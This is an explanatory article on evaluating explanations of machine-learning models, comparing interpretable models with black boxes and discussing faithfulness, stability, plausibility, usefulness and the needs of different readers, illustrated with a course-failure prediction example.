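# Evaluating explanations of machine-learning models: usefulness to the reader, for interpretable models and black boxes

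## Interpretable models, black boxes and explanations: the basic terms

A machine-learning model is a procedure for turning facts about a case into an estimate, and a computer works out the details of the procedure from past cases. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk, and universities to identify students who may fail a course. Most people who deal with a model see only its output and, in some settings, an explanation. An explanation is an account of why the model produced that output or of how the model works in general. The research field that produces these explanations is called interpretable machine learning or explainable AI, and it has put more work into making explanations than into evaluating them. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) cites a systematic review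 of explainable models for predicting student performance that found no study that had evaluated its own explanations.

### A small model and its parts

Phiri, Chaibela and colleagues (2026), in *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?*, set out to identify, by the fifth week of the semester, students at risk of failing a first-year computing course. One piece of their system is a score small enough to work out by hand:

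M = 0.1 × Q1 + 0.15 × Q2 + 0.2 × Q3 + 0.55 × T1

Q1, Q2 and Q3 are a student's marks out of 100 in the first three quizzes, and T1 is the mark in the first test. These four marks are *features*, which are recorded facts about a case that the model takes as input. The four multipliers are *parameters*, numbers inside the model that stay the same for every student and determine how much each feature counts.

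Suppose a student has quiz marks of 60, 40 and 30 and a test mark of 35. The score is 6 + 6 + 6 + 19.25, or 37.25. If the university flags everybody below 45 (an invented cut-off), the model's *prediction* for this student is "fail". A prediction is an estimate of something that nobody knows yet. In the "Terminology" chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar calls the thing to be estimated the *target*. Phiri and colleagues' target is whether a student will get less than 45% in the final examination.

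The researchers chose the weights in this score with the course instructor, who reasoned that later quizzes cover more advanced material and that the first test draws together several weeks of work. In machine learning, an algorithm instead chooses the parameters, adjusting them until the outputs fit past cases with known outcomes. This is called *training*. Phiri and colleagues then trained seven kinds of model on the records of 284 students, 98 of whom had failed. The score M was now one feature among several, alongside gender, sponsorship, a marker for the cohorts that the pandemic disrupted, and activity on the course website. The best model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It was right for 74.7% of the students whom the researchers had kept out of the training data. It predicted failure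 for 87% of those who failed and for 41% of those who passed.

### One prediction, two explanations

Suppose that a university trains two models on the four marks, and that both predict failure for the invented student.

One of them is a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction. This tree first checks whether the test mark is below 40. If not, it predicts "pass". If so, it checks whether the third quiz mark is below 50, and predicts "fail" if it is and "pass" if it isn't. The explanation for our student is the route through the tree, which led to "fail" because the test mark was below 40 and the third quiz mark was below 50. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that anyone can rewrite a decision tree as a set of if-then rules, one for each route from top to bottom. This tree has three rules,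 and a person who has read them knows everything the model does. They can also see that the first two quizzes made no difference, and that five more marks in the test would have changed the prediction to a pass.

The other model is a large *ensemble* of trees, which combines the outputs of many trees into one prediction. Phiri and colleagues trained one of these too, with the XGBoost software, and their tuning led them to 300 trees of up to seven tests each. A tree of that depth can have 128 endpoints, so the whole model can have 38,400, and a single prediction can involve 2,100 tests. Printing the route through each tree would help nobody, as Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, observe. They instead compute a list with one number for each feature, using a method with the name SHAP. For the invented student the list might look like this (the contributions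 are invented as well):

| | Mark | Contribution to the predicted risk of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: average predicted risk | | 35% |
| First test | 35 | +22 points |
| Third quiz | 30 | +11 points |
| Second quiz | 40 | +5 points |
| First quiz | 60 | −3 points |
| Predicted risk for this student | | 70% |

An explanation of this form is a *feature attribution*. The numbers add up to the model's output for the case, a property Lundberg and colleagues call local accuracy. The list shows the teacher that the test mattered most, and about twice as much as the third quiz. It doesn't show what test mark would have been high enough. It also doesn't show whether the low test mark weighed so heavily only because the third quiz had gone badly too, since a single number per feature mixes the feature's own effect with the effects of its combinations with other features. To separate these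 effects, Lundberg and colleagues developed a second table with one number for each pair of features.

The small tree is an *intrinsically interpretable model* because its designers built it so that a person can read its parameters (here the cut-offs and the order of the tests) as the reasons for its outputs. The ensemble is a *black-box model* because its parameters are too numerous and interdependent for anyone to read this way. The list of contributions is a *post-hoc explanation*, produced by a separate procedure after training.

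"Post-hoc" describes how an explanation is produced, whatever the model. People can run a post-hoc procedure on a readable model, and they sometimes run one on a substitute for the model they want to explain. Phiri and colleagues recommend their logistic regression for use, but they computed the feature contributions on the XGBoost ensemble. That ensemble was right for only 58.7% of the students kept out of training, while predicting "pass" for everyone would have been right for about 65% of the students in the full dataset. An instructor who relies on those contributions is therefore reading about a different and worse model than the one that flags the students, even though the logistic regression has its own readable weights.

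### Local and global explanations

Both explanations of the invented student's result are *local*, meaning that they account for one prediction. A *global* explanation covers the whole model. Guidotti and colleagues call interpretability global when a person can follow the entire reasoning leading to every possible outcome, and local when a person can understand only the reasons for one decision. A small tree gives the reader both kinds, because a route is a local explanation and the full drawing is a global one. The four weights of the score M are also a global explanation of that score.

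A global explanation of a large ensemble has to be assembled. Lundberg and colleagues do this by computing a local explanation for every case in a dataset and combining them. In American health data, they found mortality factors that matter greatly for a small number of people, and a ranking by average importance can make such factors look minor. A global explanation may therefore not apply to an individual case. Phiri and colleagues report that early marks are the strongest predictor overall, but this does not mean that early marks decided a particular student's case.

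Many post-hoc methods fit a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one case. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) caution that such a local approximation can mislead people who apply it elsewhere. The approximation is also not evidence that the black box as a whole deserves trust.

Even a model made of plain rules can have short local explanations and a very long global one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a loan model with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. The full model might run to several pages, but a refused applicant needs to see only one rule, for instance a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent accounts. That rule is the true and complete reason for the refusal.

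### Secrecy, complexity and size

A model can be a black box because it is too complex for people to understand or because the company that owns it keeps its parameters secret. Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a person will be arrested again, which was widely used in American bail and parole decisions when she wrote. Experts designed it by hand, without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and it has more than 130 inputs. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could interpret it if the company published it.

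The difference matters in practice because publishing a model removes its secrecy but not its complexity. If the Zambian team printed all 300 of its trees, an instructor would understand the model no better. Analysts could still study it, since they would know which features it uses and what form it takes. With a secret model, outsiders may not even be able to submit a test case and see the result. A model can also be both secret and complex. According to Rudin, companies that sell secret models have a commercial incentive to complicate them, because competitors could easily reconstruct a very simple one from its outputs.

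Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that models can't be sorted into readable and unreadable by type. A deep enough tree, an unwieldy list of rules or a linear model (a weighted sum such as M) with a very large number of features may be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) similarly holds that a person can take in a linear regression or a tree as a whole only if it is simple enough. The lecture slides *Dimensions of Interpretability* add complex interactions between features as another obstacle.

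Researchers often judge whether a model is simple enough to understand by counting, for example, the depth of a tree or the number of rules. Rudin refers to the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. But these counts only approximate understanding, and when Guidotti and colleagues surveyed the field in 2018, they found no work with real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. It is also not obvious what to count. A tree with ten levels of tests can have 1,024 endpoints, too many to memorise, yet any one prediction takes at most ten tests. Lipton therefore distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work needed to make one prediction.

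### Lipton's three senses of transparency

People had used "interpretable" and "transparent" for years without agreeing on what they meant when Lipton distinguished three meanings of "transparent". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses his division to classify models.

A model as a whole is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in a reasonable time, carry out every calculation that leads to the prediction. The score M easily meets this definition because it requires only four multiplications and a sum, but the 300-tree ensemble does not. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limited the depth of ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable.

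*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation in a model has a meaning that one can put into plain words. The 0.55 in the score M means that every extra mark in the test adds 0.55 to the result. In an ensemble of trees, each single test ("is the test mark below 40?") is readable, but nobody can follow the total. The parts of a linear model can also become hard to interpret when its builders rework the inputs. Phiri and colleagues expanded 34 raw features into 47 columns, some of which hold the square of another column or the product of two. A weight on the square of M has little meaning by itself, since M and its square always change together.

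Readers can misinterpret even a weight with a clear meaning. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Readers can see all the arithmetic in both cases, but those who took the weight for the vaccine's effect could still be badly mistaken.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on new data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that no such guarantee existed for deep neural networks, the many-layered models used for image and speech recognition. This sense of transparency is independent of the other two. For example, a linear model with ten thousand features is trained by a well-understood procedure, but no person could work through it by hand. The score M has no training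 algorithm, so this sense does not apply to it.

Lipton asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense, because models can rank differently depending on the sense used. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency than deep networks, but to predict as well they often need heavily processed inputs, which makes them lose decomposability. A deep network can instead use raw data whose meaning is plain. Post-hoc explanations are separate from these forms of transparency. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that transparency concerns how a model functions internally, while post-hoc interpretation concerns how it behaved and why.

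### The dispute over black boxes

Researchers disagree about whether a good explanation can make a black box acceptable for high-stakes decisions. Rudin argues that it cannot, and that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models, whose explanations match what the model computes. Mittelstadt and colleagues want better post-hoc explanations, especially interactive ones that help people question and contest a decision. In the *Introduction* to his textbook, Molnar suggests keeping the complex model and adding tools for interpreting it, to get both good predictions and interpretability. Lipton warns both sides that demanding transparency may mean giving up predictive power that would have helped people, and that a post-hoc explanation may be plausible but misleading.

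Part of the disagreement is about which kind of model is more accurate, and the answer varies with the data. The readable model was more accurate in the Zambian study, where the researchers attributed the tree ensembles' poor performance to the small sample. In a worked example on Open University students in *ouladFormat R package* (2025), a decision tree was right about 52.6% of the time and an ensemble of trees about 50.1%. But Lundberg and colleagues found that ensembles of trees were more accurate than linear models on three medical datasets. The other part of the disagreement is about how exact an explanation has to be. Pinto and Paquette report that some researchers consider explanations that only approximate the model misleading and harmful, while others think an approximation can give a particular user enough understanding for a particular task.

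## Why every model needs an explanation, and the criteria an explanation must meet

Pinto and Paquette think that even a linear regression or a decision tree needs an explanation, whereas the dispute over black boxes tends to treat interpretable models as an alternative to explanations. In their view, an explanation connects what is inside the model to what a stakeholder understands of it. A *stakeholder* is anyone who receives an explanation or whom the model affects, such as a developer, a teacher or a student. For a single prediction by a tree, the explanation might be how much one feature mattered. For a whole linear model, it is the coefficients, or weights, together with their meanings and interactions. If they are right, anyone who evaluates a model's interpretability is evaluating an explanation, and the same criteria apply to interpretable models and black boxes.

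### What the weights leave out

Suppose a lecturer receives only the numbers 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.55, which are all the parameters of the score M from the Zambian study. She can't use them without knowing which mark each weight multiplies and what units the marks are in. If the department recorded the first test out of 20 instead of 100, its weight would have to rise from 0.55 to 2.75 to keep every student's score the same, and a lecturer who compared the weights would think the test had become five times as important. Rizzo et al. (2025), who study explanations in biomedicine, therefore read a larger weight as a larger contribution only if the features are normalised, meaning put on a common scale. The lecturer also needs to know how the inputs are related, as the case of M and its square showed.

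*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives three reasons why people can understand a linear model. Its features correspond to observations or measurements, each weight gives the size and direction of a feature's contribution, and the contributions are added together, so each can be understood separately. But the weights don't show what each feature measures, because that depends on how people collected the data.

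Other researchers see no need for a mediator. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) treats an intrinsically interpretable model and the method that explains it as the same function. This is partly right, because no separate procedure could misrepresent the calculation to the reader. But someone still has to write the labels. If a slide for lecturers swapped the labels of the third quiz and the first test, the explanation would be false even though the model hadn't changed.

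### Evidence, interpretation and explanatory potential

Rizzo et al. divide an explanation into two parts, and their division shows what the lecturer was missing. *Evidence* is objective information taken from the model, such as its parameters, its outputs for chosen inputs, or its gradients (how fast the output changes as the input changes). An *interpretation* is a claim about what the evidence means, and in particular about how the model uses it. Applying the interpretation to the evidence gives the explanation, which answers a "why" question from the user. With f for the model, x for the input and ŷ for the output, a procedure ξ extracts the evidence and an interpretation g turns it into an explanation E:

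e = ξ(x, ŷ, f)

E = g(e, x, ŷ, f)

The lecturer had the evidence for the score M but no interpretation of it. A correct interpretation is that each extra mark in the test adds 0.55 points to the score. The model gives no support for interpreting the same number to mean that each extra mark improves the student's chances in the final examination.

Rizzo et al. regard an interpretation as a hypothesis that should be testable like any other. Their example is *attention*, a mechanism in neural networks that gives each word of a text a weight before combining the words. Many researchers assumed that a word with a large attention weight was important to the output. Rizzo et al. consider this assumption disproved. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had written more cautiously that experiments cast doubt on it. They concluded more generally that "inherently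 interpretable" is a claim that needs verification, and that such models should face the same tests as post-hoc explanations.

Evidence can also cover too little of the model. Rizzo et al. describe a model as a chain of steps from input to output, and define the *explanatory potential* of evidence as how much of that chain it can account for. Potential can be measured by breadth, which is how many steps the evidence bears on, or by depth, which is how much of each step it covers. The weights of a linear model have the maximum potential because they describe the model completely. For attention weights, they calculate potential by dividing the number of parameters in the attention layer by the number in the whole model. The SHAP method uses the model's outputs for cases close to the one being explained, so they divide the number of cases tried by the number of possible nearby cases.

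These fractions measure different things, so 20% for attention wouldn't mean the same as 20% for SHAP. If the number of possible nearby cases is infinite, which Rizzo et al. allow for, the SHAP fraction is zero however many cases the analyst tries. The concept is useful for asking what an explanation leaves out, but it doesn't yet provide a scale for ranking methods.

Rizzo et al. also suggest a way to combine the two parts into one figure for *faithfulness*, the accuracy with which an explanation reflects what the model does:

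Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ

Here εᵢ is the explanatory potential of the evidence at step i, and φᵢ is how accurately the interpretation describes that step. Suppose a model has three steps and the evidence bears only on the second, with a potential of 0.2 (the numbers are invented). Even a perfect interpretation gives a total of 0.2, and one that is half right gives 0.1. A low total can therefore come from misinterpreting the evidence or from having too little of it, and these problems need different remedies.

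By June 2023, before Pinto and Paquette's paper appeared, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues had published the same core definitions in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*. The two groups reach similar conclusions about interpretable models. Rizzo et al. reject the label "intrinsically interpretable" because some models that practitioners find easy to understand are almost black boxes to everybody else. They prefer a continuous scale of how easy it is to design an explanation for a model.

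### The hierarchy of criteria

Pinto and Paquette arrange five criteria in a hierarchy. An arrow means "is a prerequisite of":

plausibility → intelligibility → usefulness

stability → faithfulness → usefulness

*Usefulness* is how much an explanation helps its readers do what they need it for. It is at the end of both lines because it is the purpose of explaining. *Intelligibility* is how well the intended reader can understand the explanation, *plausibility* is how well it agrees with what people already believe, and *stability* is how little it changes between similar inputs. Researchers had already described all of these. Pinto and Paquette added the arrows, each of which is a claim that a single counterexample can weaken.

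### Does a useful explanation have to be intelligible and faithful?

Pinto and Paquette hold that a useful explanation must meet minimum thresholds of intelligibility and faithfulness. An explanation can meet either threshold without the other. The printout of the Zambian ensemble's 300 trees would be faithful but not intelligible. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, in which developers train a separate text generator on explanations written by people. The resulting sentences are easy to read, but nothing guarantees that they match what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about this kind of failure. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes a convincing but false account of the model's reasoning.

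An explanation can be intelligible and faithful and still be useless. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An explanation that describes which change to the input would have changed the output may be exactly right about the model, yet recommend that an applicant become younger. A heat map of a mammogram may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found, without helping with the diagnosis or with what to do next. These examples don't contradict Pinto and Paquette, who claim only that intelligibility and faithfulness are necessary.

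They don't say where the thresholds lie, and they admit that their criteria remain abstract until somebody makes them measurable in a particular setting. Jacovi and Goldberg do give a reason for preferring a threshold to a demand for perfection. An explanation of a complex model simplifies it and loses information, so for some inputs the explanation won't match what the model does. Critics can therefore refute almost any method with a well-chosen example. Jacovi and Goldberg propose that researchers instead establish degrees of faithfulness for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs.

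Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that faithfulness is the more contentious requirement. They write that perfect faithfulness may be unnecessary in some contexts, but that a high level is important. An invented case from Jacovi and Goldberg counts against even this moderate position. A system classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the right answers more often and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

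In this case, the highlighting helps users judge whether an answer is right without showing them the reasons for it, and a reliable confidence score would do the same job. Moshkovitz and colleagues make an exception for this situation, saying that faithfulness may not be required when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. Whether a useful explanation must be faithful therefore depends on what the reader needs. A student who wants to contest a prediction needs the true reasons, and so does a developer looking for a bug. Because an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg warn researchers not to treat better decisions as proof of faithfulness.

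### Does an intelligible explanation have to be plausible?

Pinto and Paquette conclude that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, since plausibility helps people make sense of things. They call it nonsensical, for example, to say that a model predicts a student is disengaged because the student did well on a problem.

But a teacher has to understand this explanation to call it nonsensical. She knows which factors the model used and whether each raised or lowered its prediction, so she could guess what it will predict for the next student who does well, even though she has no reason to think the model is good.

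Pinto and Paquette's hierarchy also conflicts with their own claim that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model. The model may be *overfitted*, meaning that it has learned accidental patterns in its training data that don't hold for new cases. A developer would find such an explanation very useful, but under the hierarchy an implausible explanation is not intelligible and therefore can't be useful. Rizzo et al. recall the well-known case of an image classifier that recognised huskies by the snow around them. An explanation that highlights the snow helps a developer because it conflicts with what she knows about dogs.

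Rizzo et al. define plausibility as agreement with the user's understanding of how the model works. This definition could preserve the arrow, but it makes plausibility hard to distinguish from intelligibility. In this sense, the snow is plausible to a developer who knows that image classifiers often pick up on backgrounds. Rizzo et al. themselves reverse the arrow, holding that an explanation's plausibility results from how understandable, informative and complete its presentation is.

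Jacovi and Goldberg mainly want researchers to keep plausibility apart from faithfulness and to state which one they are evaluating. They would exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness because, they argue, anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Pinto and Paquette also keep the two criteria apart, with no arrow joining them in their diagram, but they make plausibility a condition of usefulness, while Jacovi and Goldberg treat it as a property that an explanation may or may not have.

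Nauta and colleagues review several warnings against judging explanations by whether they look reasonable. An odd-looking explanation may mean that the model is reasoning badly or that the explanation method is faulty, and nobody can tell which just by looking at the explanation. Pinto and Paquette's diagnosis of a faulty model therefore works only if somebody has already established that the explanation is faithful. A reasonable-looking explanation can also mislead. Some heat maps for image classifiers closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using the classifier. A viewer who sees the outline of a dog may take it for the reason the model answered "dog". Researchers who insist on plausibility also risk favouring simple, expected explanations over ones that reflect the model more closely.

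### Does a faithful explanation have to be stable?

Pinto and Paquette expect similar cases to have similar explanations. If two students struggled in similar ways with the same problems, a model of their knowledge should give similar estimates for both. They argue that an explanation without this stability is hard to trust and unlikely to be faithful. In an experiment that supports this view, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The model's probability for its answer changed by at most one in ten thousand, but the explanations from several post-hoc methods changed considerably. If the model computed its answer in the same way both times, some of these explanations must have been wrong.

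The model may not have been reasoning in the same way, however. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind assume a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. They say researchers rely on this assumption, but do not endorse it themselves.

The small decision tree from the previous section violates it. The tree checks the third quiz (cut-off 50) only when the first test mark is below 40. Suppose two students both got 55 in the quiz, but one got 39 in the test and the other got 40. The tree predicts a pass for both. The student with 40 passes because of the test mark alone, while the student with 39 passes because of the quiz. The explanations differ, even though the students' marks are only one point apart and the prediction is the same. Both explanations are completely faithful, because they are the actual routes through the tree.

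Pinto and Paquette concede that a highly overfitted model might have faithful but not very stable explanations, but they treat this as a theoretical edge case. The tree example suggests that it is more common, since any model with sharp cut-offs can behave this way near a cut-off, overfitted or not. The arrow is more reliable for models whose reasoning changes gradually from one input to the next, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train their networks to do this.

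It is easy to produce explanations that are stable but not faithful. A program that gave "the first test" as the reason for every prediction would be perfectly stable but wrong about every student whose result depended on a quiz. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider stability more useful for refuting a claim of faithfulness than for proving one. Even a refutation needs some evidence that the model itself was stable, as the example of the tree shows.

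### The same criteria under different names

These criteria have many names. Researchers also call faithful explanations "accurate" or "high-fidelity", and plausibility "persuasiveness". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use three criteria, and Nauta and colleagues use twelve, which they call the Co-12 properties because each name begins with "co". The table matches them, in some cases only approximately, with the hierarchy and with the terms of Rizzo et al.

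| Pinto and Paquette | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Rizzo et al. | Nauta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | none | none | Context |
| Intelligibility | Explicitness or intelligibility | Human understandability | Compactness, composition, covariate complexity |
| Plausibility | none | Plausibility | Coherence |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness | Faithfulness | Correctness |
| Stability | Stability | none | Continuity |
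| none | none | Explanatory potential, completeness, informativeness | Completeness, consistency, contrastivity, confidence, controllability |

The names for the criteria are most consistent for faithfulness. For intelligibility, Nauta and colleagues list three properties of the explanation itself: its size, its format, and the complexity of the features in it. An analyst can assess all three without asking a reader, so they are at best signs that a reader will understand the explanation.

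The last row shows criteria that the hierarchy omits. Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers, which is close to explanatory potential. An explanation can be accurate about one step of a model and omit the rest, and Pinto and Paquette have no separate term for this. Consistency means that the same input to the same model always gets the same explanation. Contrastivity is how well an explanation distinguishes the actual outcome from other possible ones. Confidence concerns information about uncertainty, and controllability is whether the reader can interact with the explanation. Pinto and Paquette expect their list to grow and suggest a further criterion for how well an explanation fits the context in which people will use it.

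The lists also differ in structure. Nauta and colleagues want a profile that shows how far an explanation has each property, without making any property a condition of another. A profile can describe the husky explanation, which would score high on correctness and low on coherence. But it doesn't help a reader decide which scores matter, whereas the hierarchy is meant to.

### The objection that the field lacks foundations

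Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, argue in a July 2026 paper that researchers have invented methods for explaining models before settling what an explanation is, which properties it needs and how to test for them. They consider this a more basic problem than the choice of list. Faithfulness is one of their examples. Researchers test it by randomising the model's parameters, altering the input or retraining the model, and a method can pass one test and fail another. Anyone who wants to check whether useful explanations have to be faithful must therefore first choose which meaning of "faithful" to use.

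One team had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% claimed to include a user study. The team checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The figures are also based on what the papers claim and don't measure the quality of the work. Nauta and colleagues had earlier reviewed papers from 2014 to 2020 and found that one in five included a user study and a third relied entirely on individual examples that looked convincing. The two reviews used different conferences and methods, so the difference doesn't show that user studies have become rarer.

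Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating properties such as stability as hypotheses. Researchers would choose a task, such as finding errors in a model, and test whether more stable explanations help people do it. Each arrow in Pinto and Paquette's hierarchy would then be an open question whose answer might depend on the task, which fits the counterexamples better than a fixed hierarchy does. One objection is that deep learning made great progress before anyone had a theory of it, and explainability might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of success, predictive accuracy, while explainability has no comparable measure.

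They also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of the 34 who had used post-hoc methods, 26 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Yet 15 of the 34 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 had difficulty understanding the results or explaining them to end users. To check whether the explanations were correct, 15 compared them with expert knowledge. Another five did not check, but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. Many respondents were thus using plausibility as a test of faithfulness, a confusion that Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about six years earlier. The sample is small, mostly academic, and possibly biased towards people who like these methods.

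The other nine respondents had used only interpretable models. All found the explanations helpful, seven of them significantly so. None had used a quantitative measure of correctness, which Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute to such models being faithful by construction. Even so, three did not know how to check the quality of their explanations, and three had difficulty understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Nine people are too few for a comparison with the other group, but their difficulties are what one would expect if readable models need explanations too.

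## Who receives explanations and what they need them for

The feature contributions for the hypothetical failing student might be enough for a lecturer who wants to know which work to go over with him, but they would not show the student what test mark would have changed the prediction. The model and the explanation are the same in both cases, so whether the explanation is good enough depends on who is reading it and what they need it for.

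### What readers know and what they need

Researchers have usually sorted readers by expertise, from novice to expert, or by role, such as "builder" and "consumer". In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that these labels mix up what people know with what they need. A doctor and a patient are both consumers of a diagnostic model, but the doctor has medical training and must choose a treatment, while the patient must decide whether to accept it. An auditor who doesn't know how to train a model may still want to inspect individual features as closely as a developer does.

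Suresh and colleagues therefore describe knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can concern machine learning, the data domain (the subject of the data, such as medicine or teaching) or the milieu (the physical and social setting in which people use the model). In each context, it can be formal knowledge from textbooks, practical skill with tools, or personal experience. A teacher who knows nothing about machine learning may know from years in the classroom how bored pupils behave at a computer. Designers easily overlook such experience. Among 58 papers that Suresh and colleagues coded, 15 described people with formal knowledge of machine learning and 23 described people with practical skill in it, but only two mentioned personal experience of it.

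Covering the milieu requires the most from an explanation. For a loan model, Suresh and colleagues consider an explanation incomplete if it describes skewed training data but not how the skew arose, for example through redlining, the practice of denying loans to residents of certain neighbourhoods. This history is not evidence in Rizzo et al.'s sense, because nobody could extract it from the model. On this view, even a perfectly readable model lacks some of the information its readers need.

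Needs have three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, which Suresh and colleagues admit are hard to define precisely. Below them are seven objectives:

- to debug or improve the model
- to check that it complies with rules
- to decide how to act on its output
- to justify such an action to somebody else
- to find out how it uses one's data
- to learn about the subject
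- to contest a decision

The lowest level consists of tasks, such as detecting discrimination or judging whether one prediction is reliable. A task can serve several objectives. For example, a person who detects discrimination may use the finding to contest a decision or to decide how much to rely on the model in future. Tasks are the easiest level to evaluate, because a researcher can plant a fault in a model and see who finds it.

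### The questions readers ask

The framework doesn't determine which explanation a person needs for a task. For that, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, built a question bank. They listed the existing methods of explanation, worked out which questions each could answer, and showed the questions to 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. The bank has nine categories. Six concern the model's reasoning:

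- *How* does the model work as a whole?
- *Why* did it make this prediction?
- *Why not* a different one?
- *What if* the input changed in this way?
- *How to be that*: what would have to change for the prediction to be different?
- *How to still be this*: what could change without affecting the prediction?

The other three concern the training data, the output and the model's performance.

The interviews produced 170 questions that users had asked or might ask, and the bank already covered 124 of them. The researchers set aside 22 of the rest as too specific to one product and added new forms of question to cover the other 24. This is good coverage for a list that began with the available methods, but the questions came from designers at one company, who were mostly speaking for their users.

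One of the designers, who worked on a tool for managing supplies, said users need to know why a delivery will be late because the reason determines what they do next. They can do nothing about a storm, but they may be able to solve a smaller problem with a phone call. These users are asking about the delivery, so a faithful explanation of the model will answer their question only if the model has picked up the real cause of the delay.

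One reader can have many questions. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, interviewed nine doctors and research nurses about a planned system for predicting events such as unplanned hospital admissions. They asked 54 questions, between three and twelve each. The participant who asked twelve wanted to know why a patient was at risk, what had worked for similar patients, and which medical conditions the patients in the training data had. More recently, *Questions* (2025) combines the question bank with Socratic questioning to help people reflect on machine-supported decisions, and Bryan-Kinns (2026), in *Explainable AI Design Cards*, draws on it for a set of cards.

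### From an explanation to a satisfied need

An explanation can answer the right question and still not help its reader. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) describe a chain of three steps. A method provides information, the information helps a person understand the system, and this understanding affects whether the person gets what they want, which might be safety, fairness or a system they can correct. Context influences the last two steps. A nurse with ten seconds will understand less of a chart than the same nurse in a training session, and may be less free to act on it.

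A designer can use the chain to locate a failure. The method may have provided the wrong information, or the reader may have misunderstood the explanation, or understood it but been unable to act on it. Langer and colleagues also distinguish between epistemic and substantial satisfaction of a need. For example, an explanation that reveals bias lets an applicant judge whether the system is fair, but it doesn't make the system fair.

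There was little evidence for the whole chain when they wrote. They found more than 100 publications claiming that explainability helps to satisfy some need, but most didn't test the claim empirically. They also treat understanding as crucial to satisfying needs in general, which may be too strong. In Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical example of highlighted punctuation, people made better decisions without understanding the model at all. A researcher who measures only the decisions can't tell whether understanding produced them.

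### One flag, three readers

In an invented example, a mathematics tutoring program offers three hints for each problem, and the third gives the answer. A model estimates from students' clicks whether they are exploiting the hints by skipping through them to copy the answer. It flags a student who, on four of her last five problems, opened all three hints within six seconds and then typed the answer. The table lists some questions that three readers might ask, with answers based on the guide by Liao, Pribić and colleagues that matches questions to explanations.

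| Reader and purpose | Question | Explanation that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, deciding whether to speak to the student | Why did the model flag her? | The features or rule behind this prediction: three hints in six seconds, on four problems |
| Teacher | How often is the model wrong? | Its error rate, and its uncertainty about this student |
| Student, contesting the flag | Why didn't it count me as using the hints to learn? | A change that would have removed the flag, such as spending ten seconds on each hint |
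| Developer, improving the model | How does it separate exploitation from honest use? | The main features or rules of the whole model |
| Developer | What did it learn from? | A description of the training data, including who labelled the examples |

The teacher can combine the answer with what she knows about the student. If the student had already worked through the same problems on paper, the student might have opened the hints only to check her answers, which would be an innocent reason for the six seconds. The teacher couldn't use this knowledge to assess a bare probability of 80%. The developer might also ask why the model flagged this student, but would want the raw click times, in case the program had recorded them wrongly.

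The answer for the student gives her something to dispute, but she can also learn from it that leaving each hint open for ten seconds before copying the answer avoids the flag. If she did this, the model would become less useful to the teacher and the developer. An explanation can therefore help one reader while harming another, and an evaluation based only on the student's responses would miss this.

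If the model is a short decision tree, the developer can read three of the five answers from it: the rule behind the flag, the cut-off that would have changed it, and the general logic. For a black box, each of these may require a separate post-hoc method. The other two answers, the model's error rate and a description of its training data, come from testing and record-keeping for both kinds of model.

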